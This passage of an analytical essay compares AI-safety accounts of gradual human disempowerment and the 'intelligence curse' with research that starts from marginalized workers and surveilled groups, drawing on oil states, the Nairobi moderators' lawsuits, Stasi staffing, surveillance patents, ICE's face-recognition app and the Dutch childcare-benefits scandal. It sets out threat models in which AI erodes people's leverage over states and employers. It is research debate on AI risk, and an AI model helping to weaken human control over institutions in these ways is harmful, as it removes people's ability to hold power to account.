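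Kasirzadeh describes a fictional 2040 to show how this could happen. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent control over 70 percent of the world's wealth. A basic income has fallen short, partly because corporations resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fabricated media have made public debate almost impossible, and people censor themselves because they expect to be watched. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments can't organize a joint response because each is struggling with its own crises and failing infrastructure. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

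Most ingredients of the accumulative account would be familiar to a researcher in AI ethics, so it is closer in topic to the standpoint program than *Gradual Disempowerment* is. But the account's mechanism differs from both the theory of implicit alignment and the reconstruction above. Kasirzadeh describes institutions that become fragile and then break, while *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that might run more smoothly than ever but no longer serve people. The benefit claimant's experience fits the second description better, because an office can ignore her for years without any risk of breaking down.

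Standpoint researchers might also object to how Kasirzadeh selects harms. Her survey of social risks includes discrimination, citing Buolamwini and Gebru, but her 2040 scenario mentions it only briefly, as one of several rights violations, because she concentrates on harms that could affect the whole system. That focus is reasonable for studying collapse, but software could misclassify darker-skinned women for decades without contributing to one. Researchers who cared about social harms only as contributions to catastrophe would neglect those that fall heavily on a small group and don't spread beyond it. Kasirzadeh doesn't recommend this, but her argument gives people who worry about existential risk a reason to study only some of what AI ethicists study.

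The scenario is a thought experiment, and she assigns no probabilities to it. She considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but weaker evidence that societies can't recover, since most of them did.

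### Would people just let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the accumulative account leave people out. He welcomes their attention to the economy, politics and culture, but thinks they still treat technology as what drives history and society as a passive recipient. In his reading, these accounts include only feedback loops that make matters worse.

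Jedlička argues that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organized resistance. English textile workers known as the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. People also respond to what they expect, as when customers cause a bank to fail because they expect it to. He therefore thinks that fear of advanced AI could change how societies develop it before it arrives, and he calls a strong enough reaction a "social singularity". He imagines a political conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost work or autonomy to it. Because their institutions differ, he expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow separate paths, which makes a single global outcome less likely.

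Jedlička's argument comes from sociology and doesn't rely on standpoint theory, but it closely resembles what a standpoint theorist would say. If people achieve a critical understanding of power by struggling together, then a theory in which nobody struggles leaves out the process by which they would come to understand their own disempowerment. His example is Marxism, a diagnosis that organized people took up and that changed the society it described.

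He somewhat overstates how passive these accounts are. Kasirzadeh includes riots, and she describes citizens whose resistance to surveillance provokes governments into more of it. Her diagram of accumulating risk includes a zigzag line for temporary recoveries. But she doesn't explain who causes the recoveries, and the unrest in her story only speeds up the collapse, so the complaint about one-sided feedback is largely fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily", because whoever resists may lose out to competitors who don't, and a government with automated police might prevent effective protest.

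The best reply for proponents of gradual disempowerment is that even if people revolt, they will fail to restore human influence. Jedlička concedes much of this. He admits that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a suppressed uprising can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them. The dispute is then about whether people will resist while they still have the means to succeed.

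*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a reason to think that starting from marginalized lives might not lead to the theory. Culture shapes the preferences by which people judge their culture, so if AI gradually altered those preferences, people might want different things and experience no loss. This is a serious argument, but it covers only part of the theory. People who lose their jobs usually know it, and *Memetic Capture* accepts that people can in principle recognize economic and political disempowerment.

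On the cultural part of disempowerment, standpoint theory's achievement thesis implies that people can free themselves from a dominant culture's picture of them by reflecting together. If that is right, a captured culture need not be permanent. Nobody knows whether people could still free themselves this way if the friends they reflected with were increasingly AI systems.

### How far the two programs agree

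The two programs converge on most of the subject matter of gradual disempowerment. A researcher who starts from people whom institutions already neglect would come to study the loss of economic and political influence, and would probably focus more on who loses it first. She would not come to study the disempowerment of everyone, including the rich, unless she added a forecast about AI that doesn't follow from her starting point.

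The agreement on mechanism is narrower, though it may be more interesting. Both lines of thought can lead to the idea that institutions neglect people they don't need, a substantial idea that either program could have missed. The standpoint route adds that being needed protects people only if they can refuse, and that the neglect often benefits somebody. Both corrections are compatible with *Gradual Disempowerment* but would change it, since its central examples are more about incentives that trap everybody than about winners who would fight to keep things as they are.

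The two programs don't converge on priorities. Kulveit and colleagues care most about a permanent loss for all of humanity, so even a modest probability of it could outweigh a great deal of present injustice. Someone who started from the benefit claimant's life would have no obvious reason to rank the problems that way, because the claimant has already suffered much of that loss. Kulveit and colleagues still have a practical reason to study her situation. If people are protected because institutions depend on their labor, those with the least of this protection should be among the first to be treated worse as AI spreads, and researchers who watched only national averages could take years to notice.

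## Does it lead to the study of lost labor leverage?

In the theory of gradual disempowerment, people's labor is one of several things that keep institutions serving them. A related argument in AI safety makes labor central, which brings it close to subjects that researchers on low-paid work have studied for years. *Labor leverage* is the influence workers have because others need their work and they can withhold it. Workers can therefore lose it by becoming unnecessary to an employer or by losing the ability to refuse work.

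### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and large companies treat ordinary people as well as they do largely because people bring in money, as taxpayers, workers and customers, and can remove the powerful, by voting or by credibly threatening revolt. They think goodwill has little to do with it. A government that relies on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to build schools and fair courts, because educated people with secure property produce more to tax. Companies that compete for scarce staff have a similar incentive. Silicon Valley firms offer programmers stock options, fine food and laundry service to keep them from leaving for a competitor.

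AI that could do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people would remove much of this incentive. Drago and Laine begin by noting that money doesn't buy talent very well today. Gifted people are rare, investors often can't recognize them, and many of them care more about their work than about the highest offer. A capable AI system would have none of these drawbacks, since its owner could copy it and set it to any task. People with capital could then turn money directly into results, while everyone else would lose their main source of bargaining power. Talented outsiders would also lose their usual way to displace the people in charge.

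Drago and Laine expect the process, which they call *pyramid replacement*, to start with junior staff at large white-collar firms. A firm first hires fewer graduates, because that causes less trouble than firing people. Later, a recession or a bad quarter gives it an opportunity for layoffs, and the cuts move up the hierarchy as AI improves. Drago and Laine acknowledge that unions, regulation, cost and skeptical managers could slow the process, and they describe its last stage, in which a few firms have no human employees, as their most speculative claim.

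Many people reply that customers will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may still want human teachers, but parents without wages can't pay for the school, and a government that earns nothing from educated workers has less reason to. This is a good answer to anyone who infers future jobs from what customers want now. It is weaker where voters can still make a government pay for things that bring it no revenue, and Drago and Laine accept that democracy is probably necessary for any escape from this situation.

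If ordinary countries came to depend on AI companies for revenue as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that governments no longer relied on their people. Oil supplies about 30 percent of Norway's government revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's, whereas corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's in 2022.

### Evidence from oil states

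The name "intelligence curse" comes from the *resource curse*, the idea that countries rich in natural resources often have worse governments and poorer citizens than one would expect. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if it depends mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Its rulers lose little money when the schools are bad, so these states are the closest thing to a test of how governments act when they don't need their people's work.

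One of Drago and Laine's examples is poor evidence for this. They point out that the Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, while an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But they describe those minerals as untapped, and minerals that haven't been mined provide no income. The World Bank passage they quote attributes the country's poverty to a long history of war and misrule.

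*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog 2023) offers a better comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat and later earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. If rulers neglect people whose labor they don't need, Omanis should have fared about as badly.

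Eibl and Hertog agree that rulers with oil money will normally keep it for themselves and their friends. They think rulers spend it on public services instead when an organized movement with mass support tries to take over the central government, because clinics and schools can win over the movement's supporters. A separatist movement doesn't have this effect, since people who want their own state are hard to win over with clinics. Rulers without oil have the same motive to spend but less money. In the statistical tests, secondary-school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in oil states in the 15 years after such a threat began than in oil states that faced none, although the results for primary schools were mixed.

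Drago and Laine know this work and doubt that threats of revolt would solve the problem. They argue that a ruler who gave in to a threat could return to repression later, and that a state with advanced AI could detect and defeat almost any uprising. Eibl and Hertog, by contrast, expect concessions to last, because taking away a welfare program gives opponents something to rally around. Events in the Persian Gulf suggest that rulers can still withdraw some benefits. Rice University's *Mideast energy subsidy reforms succeed against the odds* (2019) describes research by Jim Krane, who found governments there cutting subsidies and raising taxes, against the predictions of rentier-state theory. The argument that AI could defeat uprisings is harder to answer. If Eibl and Hertog are right that fear of revolt made rulers generous, a ruler who no longer feared revolt would lose that reason to be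 generous.

Political scientists have also argued about whether oil keeps dictators in power. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) found no resource curse in data going back to 1800. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that this was right only up to the 1970s. No country produced much oil before 1918, and for decades afterward a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. In the 1970s governments nationalized the industry and began to collect the money themselves. Oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost exactly the same rate from 1940 to 1980, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. Andersen and Ross also criticize Haber and Menaldo for being reassured that most resource-dependent states grew more democratic, since states without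 oil did so much faster.

Scholars still disagree about whether petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers the evidence that it does robust, while others think that particular events in the Middle East and North Africa explain most of what looks like a global pattern.

If Andersen and Ross are right that oil began to protect dictators only once governments captured the profits, the political effect of AI may depend a good deal on whether states or companies collect the income from it. Drago and Laine don't draw out this implication.

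The oil evidence gives moderate support to the intelligence curse's claim that people lose political influence when the state can do without their taxes, but much less to its claim that they will end up destitute. Omanis got hospitals while the sultan kept control, and Eibl and Hertog say that oil-rich rulers prefer welfare to political reform because it lets them keep control. Even the richest oil state needs human soldiers and officials, so none of these cases shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

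### Research that starts from workers

In *Politics by Automatic Means?*, Cole, Cant and colleagues (2022) examined how much of AI ethics deals with work. Their database search for "AI ethics" returned 2,922 publications, but after narrowing these to social science about work and reading the remainder, they found only 58 that discussed AI ethics in relation to employment. They also compared four prominent sets of official guidelines, which weren't much better. The set from the President of the United States didn't mention work at all, while the European Parliament's listed workers as one of nine groups with a stake in AI.

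Cole and colleagues think the people who write such guidelines take private ownership and the ordinary employment relationship for granted, and so see the people AI affects as citizens and consumers. They don't cite standpoint theory here, and they start from documents rather than from anyone's life. But they do ask which shared assumption kept a question from being asked, which is the fifth step of the procedure assembled from Harding's work.

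They are concerned with workers who still have jobs, and worry that employers will use AI to speed up work, reproduce old biases and deny workers collective control over how they do it. They call one form of this "digital Taylorism", after Frederick Taylor, an engineer who timed factory workers' movements to standardize them. That this weakens workers' leverage is an inference, though a fairly safe one. A warehouse worker who decides for herself how to find and pack an order has knowledge that the company would lose if she left. If software tells her which shelf to walk to and how many seconds she has, the company can train her replacement in an afternoon. She then has less leverage, even though the company needs as many workers as before.

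Content moderators and data labelers are a revealing group to start with because AI companies and social media platforms rely on them directly. Some have studied their own workplaces in a project called the Data Workers' Inquiry, and moderators in Kenya have taken their complaints to court.

### The Nairobi moderators

Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, used to do most of Facebook's content moderation for Africa from an office in Nairobi. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes a former university science teacher, identified as Wabe, who came across friends' faces within weeks of starting there. In the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), moderators described watching videos of child abuse and murder for hours on end without enough counseling. Sama says it paid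 four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it requires contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained counselors.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, sued in 2022, alleging poor conditions, irregular pay, and dismissal by Sama for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in March 2023, after Sama dismissed them. According to TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions*, they say they were blacklisted when Facebook moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. Settlement talks with Meta collapsed that October.

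Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it, because it had no operations in the country and didn't employ the moderators directly. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected this argument, so the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya. But the court also overturned an order that had suspended the dismissals and required the companies to keep paying salaries during the case, so the moderators had to wait for the result without that income.

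The labor court postponed rulings in the moderators' case planned for February 12, 2026. One petitioner, Kiana Monique Arendse, said in allAfrica's *Kenya: Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry* (2026) that the long case had made it harder for her to find work and support her family. The court has also ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. allAfrica's *Kenya: Court Backs Facebook Moderators* presents this order as a victory for the moderators, but it is procedural and leaves their claims undecided.

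The moderators want $1.6 billion in compensation. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) reports that the case, whose allegations include forced labor and union-busting, was before the labor court in Nairobi on October 19, 2026, more than four years after Motaung sued. In mid-November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organization, was still calling for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing firms, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026). Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings.

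Facebook badly needed the work these people did. Meta said in 2023 that its moderators handled over two million posts a day at more than twenty sites worldwide. On a simple reading of Drago and Laine, a company that needs workers this much should take care of them, as it does when it provides laundry service for its programmers. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Meta needed moderators but could replace these particular ones. It could change contractors or move the work to another site, and the contractor could hire from a large pool of educated people with few comparable job offers.

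None of this required AI to replace anyone. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 more layoffs after Meta ended another contract, and the Associated Press doesn't attribute the decision to automation. By then the Nairobi office had stopped moderating content and was doing work such as labeling data for AI.

The Kenyan government's behavior further complicates the safety argument. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) discusses a separate lawsuit over posts during the war in Tigray and argues that the government has in effect sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. If she's right, even a state that strongly wants its people to work has a reason to side with an employer against some of them. Drago and Laine mostly treat a government's interest in productive citizens as good for those citizens, but a government that has to attract work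 from abroad may offer foreign companies a compliant workforce.

### What the ability to refuse adds

Slavery has already served as an example of workers who were needed but couldn't safely refuse to work. In the American South before the Civil War, planters and the authorities punished refusal with violence, and a runaway had few safe places to go.

The sociologist and historian W. E. B. Du Bois argued in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935) that the war changed this. As the Union army moved into the South, enslaved people left the plantations for its lines in growing numbers. Du Bois called this a general strike and thought that perhaps half a million people eventually took part. They deprived the Confederacy of labor it needed to grow food and build fortifications, and many went on to work or fight for the Union. In his view, this transfer of labor did much to decide the war and make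 emancipation unavoidable.

Du Bois began with what enslaved people did and asked what difference it made, while most historians of his day had described freedom as something that white Northerners gave to passive slaves. Harding would recommend roughly the same procedure as Du Bois's sixty years later.

"Strike" is a debatable word for it. Nobody called a strike or presented demands, many people stayed where they were, and those who left were escaping slavery rather than negotiating its terms. They also needed an army nearby, which makes the case useful here. The planters needed labor just as much in 1860 as in 1863, so their need can't explain the change, but by 1863 many more enslaved people had somewhere to go.

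Oman is almost the reverse case. Its ruler had little economic need for his subjects' labor, yet they still gained schools and hospitals. Eibl and Hertog attribute this to an organized movement that could threaten him. People can therefore sometimes win better treatment from a ruler who doesn't need their work. In both countries, people did better once they could punish those in power for treating them badly.

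### A bargaining example

A simple model from economics separates the employer's need from the worker's ability to refuse. The numbers are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose an employer and a worker together produce 100. If they can't agree, each gets a *fallback*, meaning whatever they could get without the other. If they do agree, each receives their fallback plus half of what is left over, so the worker gets:

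(100 + worker's fallback − employer's fallback) ÷ 2

| Worker's situation | Employer's fallback | Worker's fallback | Worker gets | Employer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has another option, before AI | 20 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Has another option, after AI | 60 | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Has no other option, before AI | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Has no other option, after AI | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

AI raises the employer's fallback from 20 to 60, because the employer could now get much of the work done without the worker. Both workers lose 20, which is a little over a third of her income for the worker who has another option and half for the worker who doesn't.

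Before AI, losing either worker would leave the employer with 20, yet one worker gets 55 and the other 40. A fallback far below zero can represent slavery, because the punishment for refusing to work is worse than having nothing. With a fallback of −60, the worker gets only 10, even though the employer would still be left with just 20 without her. Du Bois's general strike then looks like a sudden rise in the worker's fallback, from terrible to survivable.

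Drago and Laine notice the employer's fallback first because they are asking what AI will be able to do, while researchers who start from moderators or enslaved people notice the worker's and are likely to ask who made it so weak. The alleged blacklist in Nairobi would have weakened it directly by shutting moderators out of the obvious next job. Court delays have a similar effect, since someone with no salary can't hold out as long as Meta can.

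The model also shows why the safety argument adds something a history of past labor disputes might miss. Workers who strike together lower their employer's fallback, because the employer can't easily replace them all at once. If AI could do the work, that fallback would stay high no matter how many people walked out. A somewhat better alternative wouldn't get the first worker back to 55 either. With the employer's fallback at 60, she can get at most 40 by staying, so to earn 55 she would need an outside option worth 55. Unions and labor laws would still help her, but she couldn't also rely on her employer's need for her.

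The example leaves out a great deal, including that real bargainers don't split the surplus equally and that AI could make a worker more productive as well as easier to replace. If joint output rose from 100 to 140 as the employer's fallback rose, the first worker would still get 55. Predicting wages requires knowing which effect is larger, and the model doesn't provide that.

### Jobs in 2026

Drago and Laine predicted in April 2025 that firms would cut junior hiring first. The best-known recent evidence, from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), fits this. They found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers, though they didn't find a general loss of jobs.

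A gap like this can have other causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom. In an earlier version of the study, from 2025, Brynjolfsson and his coauthors tried to rule out such explanations by adjusting for shocks that hit a whole firm, but that adjustment doesn't remove a shock that hit only a firm's junior programmers.

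By contrast, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of chatbot use in Denmark to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours, even in exposed occupations. Their data come from an earlier period with weaker AI, so they don't refute a gap in 2026, but they do show that people can use AI widely at work for a year or two before it has any visible effect on their pay.

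Neither study measures leverage. In the bargaining example, both workers keep their jobs after AI arrives, so employment statistics would show no change even though each worker's income fell by 20. The statistics could also mislead. If the employer's fallback rose to 80, the worker with a fallback of 30 would leave, because that worker and the employer would now have more in total if they separated. The worker with no other option would stay and accept 10, and in the statistics she would appear to be the one unaffected by AI.

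Researchers could also mistake job losses for a loss of leverage. A company might hire fewer graduates while competing harder for experienced staff who can supervise AI. Jobs would then disappear, but the remaining workers would gain leverage. To tell the difference, researchers would have to check whether pay keeps up with output and whether workers who threaten to quit or strike still get concessions. If both remained true for several years as AI took over more tasks, Drago and Laine's argument would look much weaker, even if junior hiring never recovered.

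### Where the programs agree about labor

The two agendas converge more strongly on lost labor leverage as a topic than on gradual disempowerment. Researchers who start from the lives of low-paid workers already see lost leverage in outsourcing, blacklists and software that times people's movements, so they don't need a forecast about AI to study it. Safety research mainly adds scale, since Drago and Laine expect programmers, analysts and eventually chief executives to become as easy to replace as the moderators are now.

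The two programs explain different reasons why workers lack leverage. Drago and Laine explain clearly why employers and states may stop needing people, but say less about why some people whom companies badly need get so little. The moderators and Du Bois explain that. Their explanation matters for policy because a government could keep humans "economically relevant", as Drago and Laine wish, and still leave them in jobs they can't afford to refuse.

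The programs still have very different priorities. Drago and Laine fear a permanent loss of power for most of humanity, and in their account the first people affected are graduates who don't get hired by large firms. The Nairobi moderators want compensation for injuries they say they have already suffered, and their claim would be just as strong if AI never replaced another worker.

The two do share a practical interest in timing. If AI is going to reduce workers' leverage, they should be able to win more now than in ten years, so people who fear the intelligence curse have a reason to care whether workers can organize today. How much organizing now would help later depends on whether gains outlast the leverage that won them. Eibl and Hertog's work on welfare programs suggests that some do. Du Bois's book is less encouraging, because most of it covers the years after the war, when white Southerners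 took back much of what Black workers had won.

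## Does it lead to the study of AI surveillance and state control?

Police officers and soldiers are workers too, and their refusal to work is the most dangerous kind for a ruler, because a government that loses its security forces can fall within days. Safety researchers who worry about AI and state power mostly start from this fact. Standpoint researchers who study surveillance tend to start with the people the state already watches, who can rarely count on a soldier or an official to refuse orders on their behalf.

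### People who can refuse an order

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which a government's need for human police and soldiers restrains it. The government can't antagonize its security forces too much, or badly harm the part of the population they come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

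AI could weaken both restraints by reducing the number of people needed for surveillance and fighting. It might also help a state predict unrest and stop it before it puts pressure on the government. Rulers would have obvious reasons to want this. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, AI systems that someone succeeds in controlling don't take bribes, build their own power bases or object on principle. The same qualities would help an insider planning a coup, but the worry here is about governments already in power.

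Two events in 1989 suggest that refusing orders may help prevent a crackdown but won't always stop one. In Beijing that spring, Major General Xu Qinxian declined to lead his troops against the demonstrators around Tiananmen Square. The authorities imprisoned him, and other officers led the army in. In Leipzig on October 9, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed forces assembled in the city let them pass. Historians give several reasons, including the size of the crowd and a lack of clear orders from Berlin, but some members of the factory militias had also refused to turn out.

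A refusal therefore matters most when a ruler can't work around it. Suppose a crackdown needs twenty units, each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all twenty obey is about 12 percent (0.9^20). If AI allowed two units to do the same job, that chance would rise to 81 percent, and the ruler could pick the two most loyal units. The numbers are invented, and real refusals aren't independent, since soldiers watch what other soldiers do. But the example suggests that soldiers' refusals could stop being an effective check on a ruler long before a state could manage without people.

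The best evidence that AI already helps prevent protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that local governments bought more face-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases seem to have reduced later unrest. The police who used the systems were still human, so the study supports the claim about protest better than the claim about refusal.

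### How many people a secret police needed

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, gives some idea of how much labor it took to watch a population without AI. *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, a reader from the German federal archive (Bundesarchiv), puts its full-time staff at about 91,000 on October 31, 1989. That was roughly one per 180 inhabitants, compared with one per almost 600 for the Soviet KGB. BStU, the agency that formerly kept the Stasi's files, counts another 189,000 unofficial collaborators, which brings the total to about one person for every 60 inhabitants.

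Not all of the Stasi's full-time staff were spies. In the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Jens Gieseke reconstructed the staff figures from personnel records. His count includes a guard regiment and, from 1987, informants who worked full time. The ministry also employed passport inspectors and shop assistants at the housing estate where the country's leaders lived. It hid its size so well that Western publications in the 1980s guessed it had about 25,000 employees.

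Gieseke's account of how the Stasi grew is more useful for thinking about AI than the ratio is. The staff more than doubled between 1968 and 1982, and the department that tapped telephones almost quadrupled. Improving relations with the West in these years brought in visitors, diplomats and journalists for the Stasi to follow. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a freeze on staff numbers, citing the country's economic difficulties, a shortage of young people and the security risk of such a large staff. His ministry largely ignored the freeze for several years. Software that could listen to telephone calls would have eased all of these problems.

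AI might not have saved the East German government. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) argues that the Stasi, despite its enormous powers, failed to adequately predict or suppress the revolution. It shared the Communist Party's ideological blind spots and gave the leadership a distorted picture of society, which encouraged leaders to resist reform. A ruler with AI could process far more information and still refuse to accept what it meant. This is only partly reassuring, because a ruler who misunderstands the public can survive if the security forces obey.

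Governments that use AI for surveillance have also continued to hire people. While officials in Xinjiang were building a data system that picked out Uyghurs and other Muslims for investigation, the region advertised about 90,000 security jobs in roughly a year, according to a count by Adrian Zenz and James Leibold. Somebody then had to visit, question and detain the people the system identified. At least in that campaign, AI seems to have increased the demand for police.

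### Computer vision and surveillance patents

Kalluri, who wrote a 2020 *Nature* essay on how AI shifts power, published a study in the same journal in 2025 with Abeba Birhane and colleagues. They studied how far research in computer vision, which enables computers to interpret images, contributes to surveillance. They examined more than 19,000 papers published at a leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to the press release in Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*

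The researchers first read a random sample of the documents and recorded what kind of data each one described extracting. According to 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covers an earlier version of the study with fewer patents, they annotated 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. In the published version, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans. In the earlier version, only 1 percent stated that they targeted nothing human. The researchers then used a computer to search the remaining thousands of documents for words associated with surveillance, and found that about five times as many papers led to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

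The researchers also noticed that papers often call people "objects", which lets someone write about better object detection without mentioning that the objects are pedestrians or shoppers. This is a good example of the kind of assumption Harding hoped to find, one so widely shared that no one in the field had much reason to remark on it. A release from Trinity College Dublin quotes Birhane as saying that people usually think only a small part of the field is harmful, whereas her team found surveillance to be "pervasive and normalised".

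The figures support a somewhat weaker conclusion, mainly because extracting data about humans is a much broader category than surveillance. The earlier version included pedestrian detection for automated cars, which is meant to keep cars from hitting people. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that such cars still record people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. He is right about the possibility, but a technology that could be used for surveillance isn't necessarily used for it. The small sample is a lesser problem, since a random sample of 100 papers could easily give 90 if the true share were anywhere between about 83 and 94 percent.

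Another limit is that the hand-read papers were all cited by patents, so they may not represent research that nobody tried to commercialize. Companies also patent many things they never build. And the conference grew so much over the three decades that the number of papers behind surveillance patents could have risen fivefold with little change in their share.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition of surveillance research in its study of papers from 2015 to 2019. It counted algorithms, such as face recognition, that could be used to surveil individuals or groups, and warned that only a small segment of computer vision may relate to any one area of interest. The narrow definition is more useful for tracking repressive tools, and the broad one for estimating how much of the field could contribute to surveillance.

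The data also end before the latest change in the technology. Older video software could recognize only the few kinds of objects that developers had laboriously trained it to detect, and often did so badly. Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, expects it to be replaced by newer models that handle both images and ordinary language. If these work well, a guard could ask the software to find anyone who has been loitering near a gate instead of watching forty screens. Kulveit and colleagues fear that a state will no longer need people for this kind of work.

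The study has an unexpected link to AI safety. Kalluri was partly funded by a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, which has been one of the largest funders of that field. The two programs are evidently less separate than one would expect from their reading lists, though this doesn't show that they agree.

### Face recognition in US immigration enforcement

In 2025, agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs somebody's face, and the app searches for a match among photographs the government already holds, including many taken at the border. If it finds one, it can show the agent the person's name, nationality and any deportation order. According to a privacy document from the Department of Homeland Security, people can't decline the scan, and the department may keep the picture for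 15 years, even when it shows a US citizen. In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, Illinois and Chicago said agents had used the app more than 100,000 times.

Immigrants and people whom agents mistake for immigrants are the most exposed to the app. In Oregon, agents used it twice on a woman they had detained, and an official later testified that it had returned two different names. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE treated a match as definitive and allowed agents to disregard a birth certificate. The Department of Homeland Security says that the app is lawful and requires a close match.

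Someone who is wrongly identified has few good options. A detained person can ask a federal judge to order her release, but the government doesn't pay for a lawyer in immigration cases, and ICE may move her to another state before she finds one. A citizen can sue afterward, though a 2022 Supreme Court decision made it very hard to win damages from individual federal agents. She could also complain to the department's civil rights office, which lost most of its staff in March 2025. A federal judge later restricted immigration arrests without a warrant in Oregon, but the ruling didn't restrict use of the app.

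This case doesn't fit the safety argument neatly, because ICE did not use AI to replace human agents. The department announced in January 2026 that the agency had grown from 10,000 officers and agents to 22,000 in less than a year. If some existing officers had qualms about the work, the government could recruit people who didn't. The need for human consent restrains a state only if willing recruits are hard to find. The Nairobi moderators' leverage as workers was limited in the same way. The app makes each recruit more useful because he no longer needs to know how to identify people.

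### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to decide which working parents' applications for childcare benefit to check. The model gave each application a risk score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with high scores but was not told why the model had selected them.

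Once the authority suspected fraud, it could stop the payments and demand back everything a family had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over an error as small as a missing signature. This policy harmed tens of thousands of families, and parents with low incomes or a migrant background were especially likely to be among them. Some lost their homes or their marriages. It isn't known how many were harmed because of the model, since officials also investigated whole childcare agencies by hand, and the harsh repayment rule applied to everyone.

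These parents formally had more redress than the woman in Oregon, since they could object to the authority and then go to court, but it was difficult to answer an accusation that no one would explain. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice. The government then promised each of them at least €30,000 and resigned the following month, but many parents waited years for their money.

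People staffed every stage of this process, and almost any of them could have refused. One who did was Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, who wrote a memo in 2017 saying that the authority had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors set it aside. Most of her colleagues seem to have believed that they were stopping fraud. Human discretion does little to protect people whom officials already distrust, and even less when the officials can't see the reasons for a decision.

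This problem is suggested by Kulveit and colleagues' own argument. If a government has to avoid harming the groups that supply its police, it has less reason to hold back against groups that supply few of them. Researchers who start from the lives of immigrants or benefit claimants would find this gap hard to miss. This also leads to a testable prediction that security forces refuse orders more often when the targets resemble them.

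### Do marginalized groups give early warning?

A common argument for starting research from the lives of powerless people is that the state tries out new tools on them first. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks describes a mother on public assistance whose caseworker tracked her purchases through her benefit card. The woman told Eubanks that everyone else should pay attention because they would be next. If she was right, safety researchers who want to know how governments will use AI on everyone should look at how governments use it on claimants and migrants now.

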